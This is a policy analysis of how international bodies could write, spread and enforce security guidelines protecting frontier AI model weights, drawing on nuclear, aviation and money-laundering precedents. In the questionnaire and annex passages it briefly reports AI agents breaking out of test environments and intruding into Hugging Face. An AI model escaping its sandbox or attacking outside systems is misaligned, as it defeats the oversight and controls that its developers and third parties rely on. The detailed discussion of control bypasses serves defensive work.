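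From 2027, large private developers must tell the state of Illinois who owns 5% or more of the company, or has done so in the previous five years. The state collects this information for its register and does not vet the owners. A small change could make the rule useful for security, since a security agency could use the same list to look for investors with ties to foreign intelligence services.

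The largest gap is in protecting algorithmic insights, because no public government text sets specific rules for protecting training methods. Legislators concentrated on weights and catastrophic harm, and trade-secret law already lets a company sue a thief or ask prosecutors to act. But as the Ding case showed, that law mainly works after documents have been stolen.

A drafter could take much of an SL3 guideline from existing texts: the protection of weights from the EU code, the reporting deadline from New York and Illinois law, and the rules on auditor independence from Illinois law. SL4 and SL5 would mostly require new text, based on RAND's lists and the SL5 draft. Countries would have to accept those duties before any government has tried enforcing them at home.

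## How an intergovernmental body writes and spreads a guideline

An intergovernmental body can write a guideline, but it rarely has power over a company. A laboratory has to follow the guideline only if a government makes it law, or if a supplier or customer puts it in a contract. The most useful precedent is nuclear security. In the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began publishing INFCIRC/225, its advice on physically protecting nuclear material from thieves and saboteurs. The agency has never been able to order anyone to follow this advice, but many national laws and trade agreements now require it.

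The IAEA is working on Revision 6. The project plan, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), gives dates for the steps up to publication:

| Step | Who acts | Dates for Revision 6 | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A committee of member states | July 2019 to late 2024 | Laws and contracts already cite the old text |
| Expert drafting | National experts and agency staff | January 2025 to February 2027 | Four related texts have to be consistent |
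| Comment by states | Review committees, then all member states | March 2027 to February 2028 | Any state can object |
| Adoption | The committee and agency managers | March to December 2028 | Changes need consensus |
| Publication | The agency | April to June 2029 | Delays from earlier steps |
| National adoption | Regulators, legislators, exporting countries | After publication | Some agreements cite an older revision |
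| Training and help | The agency and its members | Continuous | Too few trained officials |
| Revision | Member states, through a new mandate | 18 years between Revisions 5 and 6 | States want a stable text |

### From mandate to publication

The IAEA spent longer getting approval to revise NSS No 13 than it plans to spend revising it. Starting in July 2019, it held three meetings on whether the text needed changing, with more than 100 participants from over 60 states. In December 2020, a committee of member states recommended a limited revision. The committee approved the project at the end of 2024, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025). Under the plan, drafters are to avoid changing the structure or the level of detail, because states value a stable text.

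*Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010) describes the drafting of Revision 5, which began with a meeting of 20 experts from 14 states in October 2007. This was the first revision since the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the draft did not contain the word "terrorist". It did not need to, because Revision 4 had introduced the design basis threat, a state's own description of the attackers that a nuclear site must withstand. A state worried about a new kind of attacker can change this description without waiting for the IAEA. An AI guideline could work the same way, with RAND's five attacker capacities as a common scale. It would also need to set a minimum level of attacker, or two states could plan for very different attackers when protecting equally dangerous models.

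Member states get about four months to comment on a draft, and the drafters take another four to respond. Six committees, including those for nuclear safety, transport and waste, also review Revision 6. Lackner points out that all member states must agree to any change, so in principle one government can hold up the rest.

Adoption is simpler because the text is only advice. The committee approves the final draft, and a deputy director general decides whether it needs more consultation. The IAEA's Board of Governors does not vote on it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

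The IAEA published Revision 5 in January 2011, five months after the comment period closed. The plan for Revision 6 allows about a year and a half. The NNSA, the American nuclear security agency that led the work on Revision 5, describes that work as a five-year effort and links the publication to the 2010 summit of world leaders in Washington. Pressure from heads of government may have helped speed up the last steps.

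### How nuclear advice gained force

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1972 | A panel of experts writes the first recommendations |
| 1975 | The IAEA publishes a revised version as INFCIRC/225 |
| 1977 | Revision 1 sorts nuclear material into categories by risk |
| 1980 | The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty, opens for signature |
| 1987 | The treaty enters into force |
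| 1989 | Revision 2 appears |
| 1993 | Revision 3 brings the advice into line with the treaty |
| 1999 | Revision 4 adds the design basis threat and a chapter on sabotage |
| 2001 | The IAEA's board adopts 12 principles drawn from Revision 4 |
| 2005 | States adopt an amendment that puts the principles into the treaty |
| 2011 | Revision 5 appears |
| 2016 | The amendment enters into force |

Much of the pressure to follow the advice came from exporting countries. Everton and colleagues explain that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require the other country to apply INFCIRC/225 to the uranium, and that the United States and Canada have similar agreements. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, use INFCIRC/225 to judge whether a buyer's protection is good enough. A government may accept a rule as a condition of buying fuel even if it would refuse the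 same rule as an order from the IAEA.

Mangan and Kessler recount that Revision 1 also entered national regulations and supply agreements, and that it formed the basis for the treaty's levels of protection. The text lets each state choose between prescribing measures, such as a certain kind of fence, and prescribing results, such as stopping a given attacker. According to Lackner, many regulators say they follow its spirit but not every word. This flexibility makes the advice easier to adopt, but makes it harder to tell whether two countries offer the same protection.

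The treaty binds its parties, but the original version mainly covered international transport and dealt more with what to protect than with how to protect it. The 2005 amendment extended the treaty to use and storage within a country, and to sabotage. Five years later, the amendment still didn't have enough ratifications to take effect. It entered into force 44 years after the first recommendations.

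Drafters of AI guidelines will want a faster route, and supply contracts may offer one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them treat advanced chips like nuclear material, as a scarce input that suppliers can control. A chip exporter could, for example, sell only to laboratories that follow a security guideline. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital, general-purpose, hard to detect, and developed by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

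Supply contracts would probably have less force in AI, because a chip works for years after the sale, while a reactor regularly needs new fuel. The United States also hosts the leading laboratories and the main chip designer, so American export terms would bind foreign buyers but not the laboratories at home. The Taiwanese manufacturers that make the chips could in theory demand better security from American customers, but they would risk losing business and starting a dispute with the US government.

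### Aviation's notice of differences

States have a stronger duty in civil aviation. When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopts a standard, each state must either apply it or notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. ICAO's 2013 paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* distinguishes standards from recommended practices, for which ICAO encourages but does not require this notice.

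A new standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption, according to ICAO. States then have about four months to reject it. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an amendment fails if more than half of them disapprove, which had not happened in over 70 years. The amendment usually applies eight months after adoption, and a state that intends to differ must give notice a month before it applies. A state that stays silent has accepted the standard, so ICAO can act without every government's agreement.

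Reluctant states can stay in the system by giving public notice of where their rules fall short of the guideline. Under an AI guideline, a state might accept most of the text but declare that it does not require laboratories to vet their staff. A foreign company could then decide not to store its model weights in that state.

In practice, many states neglect the duty. In 2013 ICAO called the situation "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to give proper notice had no effective procedure for identifying differences. Translation caused misunderstandings, and so did standards that specified a result without explaining how to achieve it. After an amendment took effect, ICAO needed an average of 22 months, and sometimes 45, to publish the differences that states had reported. By then the information was often out of date, which gave states less reason to report. ICAO was already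 moving the system online.

### Training, help and revision

A regulator that has never inspected an AI laboratory will need help applying a guideline. ICAO found that 52% of the states it had audited had no formal training programme for the officials involved. In response, it began preparing computer-based courses and planned to have guidance ready when it adopted a standard. Regional organisations also help. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a video workshop at which officials from 15 European states practised filing differences.

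An AI body could start with the roughly 30 countries that host public cloud regions with chips suited to AI. Even a country without a frontier laboratory may hold a foreign company's weights, and its regulator would have to judge whether the data centre protects them. Some kinds of help will be harder to give. According to Hatz, Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex technology requires close technical contact and much trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A course on background checks would reveal little, but advice on securing accelerators might reveal how the helper protects its own.

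The text also has to keep up with new threats. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues point out in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* that the IAEA first recommended protecting digital systems in the 2011 revision. By Lackner's count, that revision mentions cyber attacks in only two places. The next revision is due in 2029.

Researchers disagree about how much to change in one revision. Bunn and colleagues have suggested extensive updates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, also wants stronger text that draws on security practices in other industries (NTI 2026). Lackner prefers to concentrate on a few priorities, including computer security and insider threats, because states would adopt a short list of changes sooner. States might still be writing a very ambitious revision into their national rules when the next one appeared. Some agreements require the parties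 to follow all future revisions, but many cite a particular one, so the parties can keep following an outdated standard.

Even one new sentence in a guideline can be expensive to follow. INFCIRC/225 had long let states protect highly radioactive material less strictly, because the radiation would disable a thief. Under Revision 5, states should reconsider this if the attacker may be willing to die. A site that moved its material into a higher category as a result might need new barriers and more guards. AI laboratories could face similar costs whenever cheaper attacks led a guideline to require a measure at a lower security level than before.

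### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The nearest AI precedent was written much faster but requires much less. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. One of its 11 actions is to invest in "robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", such as protection for model weights and algorithms. The code is voluntary and does not specify a level of protection.

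In 2024 the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that often writes policy standards, to find a way to monitor the code. A pilot that summer involved 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*. The resulting questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, opened in February 2025. A simpler version followed in May 2026, aimed partly at small firms and at companies that use AI without developing it. The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it.

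By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Amazon reported in 2025. Google also took part in the first round, according to *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025). Opening the scheme to more organisations has increased the number of reports, and the list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. It still does not include the frontier laboratories Meta, xAI and Mistral, or any leading Chinese laboratory.

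The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked how companies limit access to unreleased weights and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats, but not which attackers they expect to stop. OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that only people whose roles require it can access unreleased weights, and that it has a dedicated insider-threat team and an independent security audit at least once a year. Anthropic answered the same question in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by referring to its own website. Hersey reports that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

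The OECD publishes the companies' answers without review and relies only on the companies to confirm that they are accurate. It also says that its recognition of a company does not certify that the company follows the code.

A company can answer a questionnaire accurately and still leave out a danger. In response to the question about secure testing, OpenAI described restricted access, logs and monitoring to keep models and sensitive data from leaking. The question did not cover whether a model could break out, and fifteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

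Several participating companies found that reporting improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, according to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*. Reports would be more useful to outsiders if the form included questions about specific facts, such as how many employees can copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

### One clause from draft to company procedure

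Suppose an international body wants that number to be zero, and its experts propose the clause "two people must approve any copy of the weights". They first have to define "copy". Chips load the weights into memory whenever a model starts, and training software saves new versions at regular intervals. If all of these counted, staff would spend nearly all their time approving copies. The experts might define a copy as any transfer of weights to a device or place that is not on the laboratory's register. The definition should include compressed and partial files, because a thief could take the weights in pieces. It should also require both approvers to be human, since AI agents now do much of the work at leading laboratories.

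The method of choosing approvers also affects security. Suppose each copy needs approval from two of ten people, and a spy service has an independent 20% chance of recruiting each of the ten. The service then has a 62% chance of recruiting at least two. If the person requesting the copy can choose the approvers, those two are enough. If software picks two of the ten at random, the chance that both work for the service is only 4% per request, and a request that reaches an honest approver may expose the plot.

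When the draft goes to governments, one might object that its only laboratory has too few vetted staff to find two approvers at night. Another might want an exception for emergencies. The drafters could let one person delete or disconnect a copy in an emergency, but never create one. The clause would then appear in several texts, each more detailed than the last:

| Text | Who writes it | What it might say |
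|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The international body | States should ensure that no single person can copy protected weights |
| Public guide | The body's experts | Two people, neither of whom made the request, approve each transfer to a new device or place |
| Restricted annex | Experts cleared to see sensitive material | How to detect attempts to avoid the check |
| National rule | A regulator | Developers must comply by a set date and keep records for five years |
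| Company procedure | The laboratory's security team | Which system staff use, who may approve and whom to call if it fails |

A regulator could require the two approvals, or require only that no single employee can copy a protected file. It could test compliance by having a trusted employee try to copy a dummy file alone. In California and Illinois, the clause could matter even without a new rule, because the laws there already refer to international standards.

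Existing laboratories may object to the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a related problem when its staff proposed a two-person rule for certain work with nuclear material. One commissioner voted against publishing the proposal because the staff had not properly addressed the rule on imposing new requirements on existing facilities. An AI regulator could prepare for objections about cost by estimating it beforehand and giving laboratories time to replace systems that can't enforce the clause.

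At the company, an engineer who needs a model in a second data centre would file a request giving the model's name, the destination and the reason. The software would pick two approvers, each of whom would supply part of the key that unlocks the file. The software would then log the transfer, add the new location to the register and set a date for deleting the copy. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to its weights. Its *Voluntary Commitments* connects its protection of weights to California's SB 53 and the Hiroshima code, so a company may be able to meet several sets of rules with one procedure.

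### Public and restricted parts

Drafters can publish the duties in a guideline but restrict details of the procedure that would help a thief, such as what triggers an alarm. In nuclear security, INFCIRC/225 is public, but states protect information about how particular sites apply it. Draft guidance from the IAEA (2025) covers national rules for keeping such information confidential. A US regulation generally requires people to have a work-related reason and an FBI criminal-records check before they see protected details of nuclear security (FindLaw). In 2013, ICAO wanted to make information about states' differences from its standards more widely available, except for differences from its aviation security standards.

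Drafters could decide what to restrict based on whether a measure still works when the attacker knows about it. Two-person approval and a hardware limit on outgoing data still work, but a decoy system is useless once a thief knows it is a decoy.

A restricted annex would still reach the member states, and some of their intelligence services may want to steal the weights. Giving it to 193 governments might keep it from criminals but would not keep it from the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. The annex should therefore explain methods, while each laboratory shares its actual settings only with its national regulator. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, as critics of the unpublished American testing framework have complained. The body could reduce this problem by having independent researchers with security clearances review the annex.

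### A quicker route for technical annexes

A limit on training compute can become outdated before it takes effect. Suppose a body took two years to adopt a limit and another eight months to apply it, as ICAO typically does. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the main estimate by Ho and colleagues, that need would fall by a factor of about 120 over the whole period. At Epoch AI's slower estimate of 2.8-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 16. If the body needed only the eight months, the factor would be about 3.3 at the faster rate and 2 at the slower one.

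Drafters can put the parts of a guideline that change quickly in separate documents. While INFCIRC/225 stayed the same between early 2011 and late 2024, the IAEA issued 29 new publications and seven revisions in its nuclear security series, many of them more detailed guides. A draft resolution in ICAO's 2013 paper would keep technical specifications in separate documents where possible and let the organisation's governing council change them without consulting member states, provided that someone had properly verified them.

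Governments may not want to be bound by a text they have not seen, and they can struggle to keep up with amendments. ICAO found that frequent amendments were one reason states failed to report where their rules differed from its standards, and a draft resolution limited each annex to one amendment a year. A later paper submitted to ICAO asked it to investigate why states still had trouble meeting the dates for some standards.

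An AI body could base the timing of each change on how long laboratories need to carry it out. It could review compute thresholds and lists of attack methods every year, with changes taking effect after 60 days unless a third of the members object. A state that disagreed could give notice that it was keeping the old version. Requirements for buildings and chips should change rarely and with several years' notice. A warning that AI agents are attacking the systems around their test environment should not have to wait for an annex, because the body could send it to every laboratory as advice the same day.

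## How compliance could be checked and enforced

A laboratory can buy software that requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights and still leave one administrator able to bypass it. Anyone who checks the rule has to find out whether it works, because the company's written policy will look the same either way. States have used or proposed five ways of checking such rules, listed here from the least to the most intrusive:

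| Method | Evidence about the two-person rule | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company's description of its procedure | An administrator who can copy weights alone |
| Peer review by invitation | Visiting experts' opinion of the sites they saw | Other sites, and advice the host ignored |
| Audit of the national regulator | The law, the regulator's tests and its penalties | A regulator that is lenient with a favoured company |
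| Site inspection | Transfer records and an attempt to copy a dummy file | Copies that never entered the records |
| Hardware attestation | A signed count of copies from a tamper-resistant device | Copies made without the device, or one person using both approvers' keys |

### Self-reports and invited reviews

The OECD already collects self-reports under the Hiroshima code, but nobody reviews the answers. A company that writes "two people approve each copy" may be describing its policy accurately but overlooking an administrator who can copy the model weights alone. If companies instead had to report how many employees can copy the weights alone, an inspector or a former employee could later prove the answer "none" false, so a company's lawyers would probably want someone to test that answer before the company submits it.

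Peer review lets outside experts assess a country's security, but only if the country wants them to. Since 1995 the IAEA has offered countries such reviews through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). Five to nine experts usually spend two weeks comparing a country's nuclear security with the relevant treaties and INFCIRC/225, according to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016). The service's guidelines describe a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit". The host decides whether to release any of the report, and the IAEA's press release usually leaves out the findings. By 2016 only the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published results about their national rules.

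Many countries have accepted these terms. By 2023 the IAEA had completed 100 missions in 60 countries, though 60 of the missions were in Europe and only two in North America. France, Britain and the United States have all hosted one, so even states with nuclear weapons will sometimes let foreign experts review their security.

There is much less evidence that the hosts followed the advice. Only 22 of the 100 missions were follow-ups, which take place only if the host asks. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) credits the service with "tangible improvements" but does not measure them. Missions are also infrequent. Nilsson and colleagues thought regular reviews would require about 20 missions a year, but the total rose from 74 in October 2016 to 100 in 2023, fewer than four a year.

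An AI laboratory trying to follow the two-person rule could learn a lot from such a visit. For example, the experts might notice that both approvers report to the manager who requests most of the copies. But a laboratory that wanted to cheat could show them its best data centre and ignore their advice.

### Audits of national regulators

An international auditor can check a government's supervision without entering a laboratory. To audit the two-person rule, it would read the law, count the regulator's inspectors and ask how often they had tried to copy a dummy file with only one approval. It would also check what happened to companies that failed this test. The auditor learns about the laboratory only through the regulator, so a regulator that protects a national champion can mislead the auditor.

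The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments and publishes how far each one complies with its aviation safety standards. It cannot punish a state itself, but other countries can. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that country's oversight below ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fall short.

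Audits can also lead to help for the country audited. After an audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved the concern.

Trager and colleagues also point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The decline is weak evidence that audits work, because aircraft, engines and navigation improved greatly over the same period and ICAO's universal safety audits began only in 1999. ICAO audits aviation security separately and keeps the detailed findings confidential, so outsiders can't use them to measure compliance.

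The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Experts from other countries assess a government's laws and procedures against 40 recommendations and its results against 11 outcomes, one of which is whether criminals lose their money. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them.

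Compliance with the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But the FATF measured this itself, and the figure mostly reflects what is in countries' rules. Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess, so nobody knows how much of it the FATF has prevented. No comparable compliance figure exists for the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which reviews countries' nuclear security.

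An AI auditor could make the mistake of counting the countries that had passed a two-person rule without checking whether laboratories followed it. Certificates often fail because practice doesn't match them, according to Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the better model because it judges results separately from laws. A useful measure would be the share of tests in which one person managed to copy a dummy file alone, provided that someone other than the regulator chose some of the laboratories tested.

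These precedents differ in too many ways to prove what caused compliance. Still, IPPAS teams examine sites closely, but a bad result has no automatic consequence. The FATF and ICAO, by contrast, can affect a country's access to foreign banks and airports. Trager and colleagues also cite a study of international treaties by Hoffman and others, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or finance provisions did better.

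### Inspecting a laboratory

The IAEA's nuclear inspections show how much work regular site visits take. The agency reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at about 350 and the whole agency's budget at €384 million. The inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, not whether it protects that material from theft. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* states that responsibility for security within a state "rests entirely with that State".

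An AI inspectorate could be small if international rules concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, as Belfield (2024) expects in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes that the inspectorate first compare what companies publish with what they promised, then try remote monitoring, and only later send auditors to data centres.

Model weights would be harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal its container and check later whether the seal is intact. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so finding every registered copy where it should be doesn't show whether unregistered copies exist. Inspectors would need evidence from the copying process itself.

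The dummy-file test is the simplest check. An inspector chooses an administrator, who tries to move a harmless file of realistic size to a new device without a second approval. If the transfer succeeds, the company's controls do not enforce the second-approval rule, even if its policy includes it. A failed transfer shows only that this administrator could not move the file by that route on that day.

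Inspectors can also draw past transfers at random and ask for both approvals. If a share *p* of the recorded transfers lacked a second approval, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of transfers break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore works well against carelessness, but it is much weaker against a single theft, and a thief needs only one copy. If only one of 5,000 transfers were a theft, the same sample would have a 6% chance of including it, and no chance if the thief kept it out of the log.

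Undeclared sites are another problem. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number, keeping an international register of owners and auditing chips at random. This could help find a secret training run, which needs a huge number of chips. It would be less useful for finding a stolen model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

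Trager and colleagues would leave inspecting companies to national regulators. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries that have adopted common minimum standards and can enforce them. In one version, a country would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to protect models from attackers and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

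Certified countries would enforce the guidelines by refusing to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. For the two-person rule, the organisation would check whether a country's regulator made its laboratories follow the rule. If it did not, the country could lose its certificate, which could hurt all its AI companies, including those that had followed the rule.

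Punishing a country usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave that to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. The restrictions would then apply by default, and governments would need to make an effort to avoid imposing them. The weakness is that one important market could leave and others might follow.

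A large state with leading laboratories would keep access to certified markets and know that foreign competitors had to meet the same minimum. Its own regulator would carry out the inspections, so foreign officials would see fewer of its companies' secrets. It might also get a reserved seat on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA.

But a large state can also stay out and withstand the sanction, so the sanction is weakest against the countries whose laboratories matter most. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes cites. Countries that banned American AI would lose access to many of the best models, and they could hardly stop the United States from getting chips that American companies design.

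A small state has more to gain from joining. It needs imported chips and models, and it could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf instead of building an expert regulator. Its own authorities would still impose the penalties. A country with no AI developer might have only a foreign company's data centre to supervise, where inspectors would check that no one person could copy the model weights. In exchange, the state would have to enforce standards it might have little influence over.

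**A state outside the scheme** would lose customers and legal supplies of chips. Its laboratories would have fewer rules, which might attract companies that found the guideline too expensive to follow, but only if they could still get enough computing power. The state could also smuggle chips, build its own or download open-weight models.

The import ban would be difficult to apply to such a state because a customs officer can't tell whether the engineer who designed a pump used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. They also argue that the restrictions would be compatible with world trade law, which has exceptions for safety and national security. An exporting country would probably dispute this in a particular case.

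Chips are easier to control, and Belfield relies mainly on them. Under his proposal, an international agency would monitor the companies' projects directly, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by nuclear exporters has between six and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that his case would be much weaker if significant algorithmic improvements reduced the need for chips. Better algorithms already reduce that need every year, so a ban would have to cover ever smaller quantities of chips to have the same effect.

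Any certifier would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a system produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model. Two countries could therefore pass identical two-person rules that covered different models. The organisation would need its own list of protected models before it could say that both complied.

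### Inspectors who could leak the defences

Security inspections create a risk of their own, because a thief could use an accurate report of a weakness to plan a theft. For example, an inspector should report that one person can approve copies on the night shift, but a spy would also want to know this. States may also send spies as inspectors. Trager and colleagues mention a widespread belief that some states have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

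One proposal is to use national regulators as a "firewall". The regulator would see the laboratory's defences and give the international organisation only the information needed to judge the regulator. Fewer foreigners would have access to the defences, but the organisation would have to trust a regulator that may have a reason to hide failures.

For information that must cross the border, Trager and colleagues point to how the IAEA handles intelligence from member states. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements, only a few see the material, and a state can brief the director general in private. A regulator could report an approval failure in the same way and publish only that it had found a serious fault and when the laboratory fixed it.

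Inspectors of chemical plants face a similar problem, because a plant may have trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The host can then use managed access, a set of limits on what inspectors see. It may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
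- restrict chemical analysis to showing whether banned substances are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them

If the host withholds full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

A laboratory could apply this to the two-person rule. Staff would cover every screen except the one used for the dummy-file test. Inspectors would see whether the system refused the copy but not how it detected the attempt. They would also choose which storage systems to test, so that the laboratory couldn't steer them away from a faulty one. If one of 20 systems had a bypass and inspectors tested five at random, they would have a 25% chance of testing the faulty one. Repeated visits would raise that chance, unless the laboratory moved the bypass or learned the date in advance.

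Governments have little experience with challenge inspections, the most intrusive form of managed access. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating, or members may have thought an accusation would do too much political damage. An AI scheme should therefore include some random inspections, so that a visit doesn't require one government to accuse another.

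### Proving a fact without revealing the secret

Some of the inspectors' checks could be automated. For example, a laboratory could compute a digital fingerprint of its transfer log every night, using the method that already protects weight files, and send it to the regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the entries. When inspectors later ask for a sample of entries, they can use the fingerprint to check that the entries were in that night's log, so nobody can invent a missing approval afterwards. This method would not detect a transfer that was never logged.

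Hardware attestation can help with that gap. Suppose the key that decrypts the weights for a transfer exists only inside a tamper-resistant device. The check would work like this:

1. The device releases the key only after two approvals and adds one to a counter.
2. An inspector sends the device a random number.
3. The device signs a message containing that number, the counter and a fingerprint of the software it is running.
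4. The inspector checks the signature, compares the software with the approved version and compares the counter with the log.

The random number prevents the laboratory from reusing an old answer. If the counter shows 412 releases and the log has 409 entries, three transfers are missing from the log. The inspector learns this without seeing the model, the destinations or the alarm settings.

The device can't detect whether one person holds both approvers' keys, so staff still need separate logins and inspectors still need to interview them. It also can't detect copies made before the laboratory installed it, or weights that an intruder reads from a chip's memory. Anyone relying on the device must also trust its manufacturer, which could build it to sign false statements. China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a device made by a company from the other country. Both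 could examine the design and test samples, though this would not reliably reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

| Technique | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of transfer logs | Nobody changed the log afterwards | Usable now |
| Key device with two approvals and a signed counter | How many transfers the device allowed | Two-approval devices are on sale; an international version would need a trusted design |
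| Timed challenges to random chips | Whether a chip may be busy with undeclared training | Proposed in 2023; needs trials |
| Chips that enforce agreed rules | Whether approved software controlled a computation | Proposals; older chips lack the necessary features |

The timed challenges, which Belfield takes from work by Shavit, are puzzles that an idle chip can answer quickly. A late answer suggests that the chip is doing something else, but does not show the auditor what it is computing. The challenges could expose a secret training run but would not help check compliance with the two-person rule, since copying a file hardly uses the chip.

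Gomes is more interested in chips that can attest to what they are running. One design, FlexHEG, would put a secure module next to the chip to enforce rules the parties had agreed on. He argues that hardware can restrict how people use a model, but that holding anyone accountable for misuse still takes institutions and liability law.

For now, these tools can help a cooperative laboratory prove that it follows the rule. But neither they nor confidential computing is yet strong enough to catch a government that owns the building, can open the devices and has years to look for a flaw.

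### An international incident exchange

Incident reports can reveal failures that inspectors miss. If thieves defeat one laboratory's approval software, other laboratories using the same product need to know within hours. An information exchange could pass on the product's name and the method of attack without naming the victim.

The IAEA runs a comparable exchange for lost, stolen and smuggled nuclear material, called the Incident and Trafficking Database. States had reported 4,626 incidents to it by the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The database groups incidents by whether a link to trafficking or malicious use is likely, unlikely or undetermined. An AI exchange could use the same categories, so that a laboratory that finds an unexplained copy of its weights can report it before knowing whether a spy or a careless engineer made it.

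The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* shows that only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents in 2025. They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024, and the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases. The other 111 states may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether security is improving.

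Companies have good reasons not to report a theft. A report could lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and other attackers might learn from it that a weakness exists. A company may also hope that the copy the intruder made never left its network. For governments, admitting a theft can show a rival how the government detected it, and an intelligence service may be using the same flaw against someone else. A government that suspects another member of the theft is unlikely to want to send that member the details.

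States seem more willing to share successes. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices that IPPAS teams have observed, with more than 500 entries by 2023. Hosts must agree to each entry, and only designated contacts in each country can read them.

An AI exchange could make reporting safer by separating warnings from investigations. Laboratories would send technical warnings directly to a small secretariat, which would remove names and pass the warnings on the same day. National regulators would get the full report through a separate channel. The guideline could bar regulators from using a promptly filed report as the only basis for a fine, while keeping penalties for the underlying breach and for hiding it. The exchange should also accept reports from victims, cloud companies and evaluators, because they can reveal incidents that the responsible company has missed or withheld.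 Hugging Face, for example, announced the July intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own models.

### When a powerful member refuses

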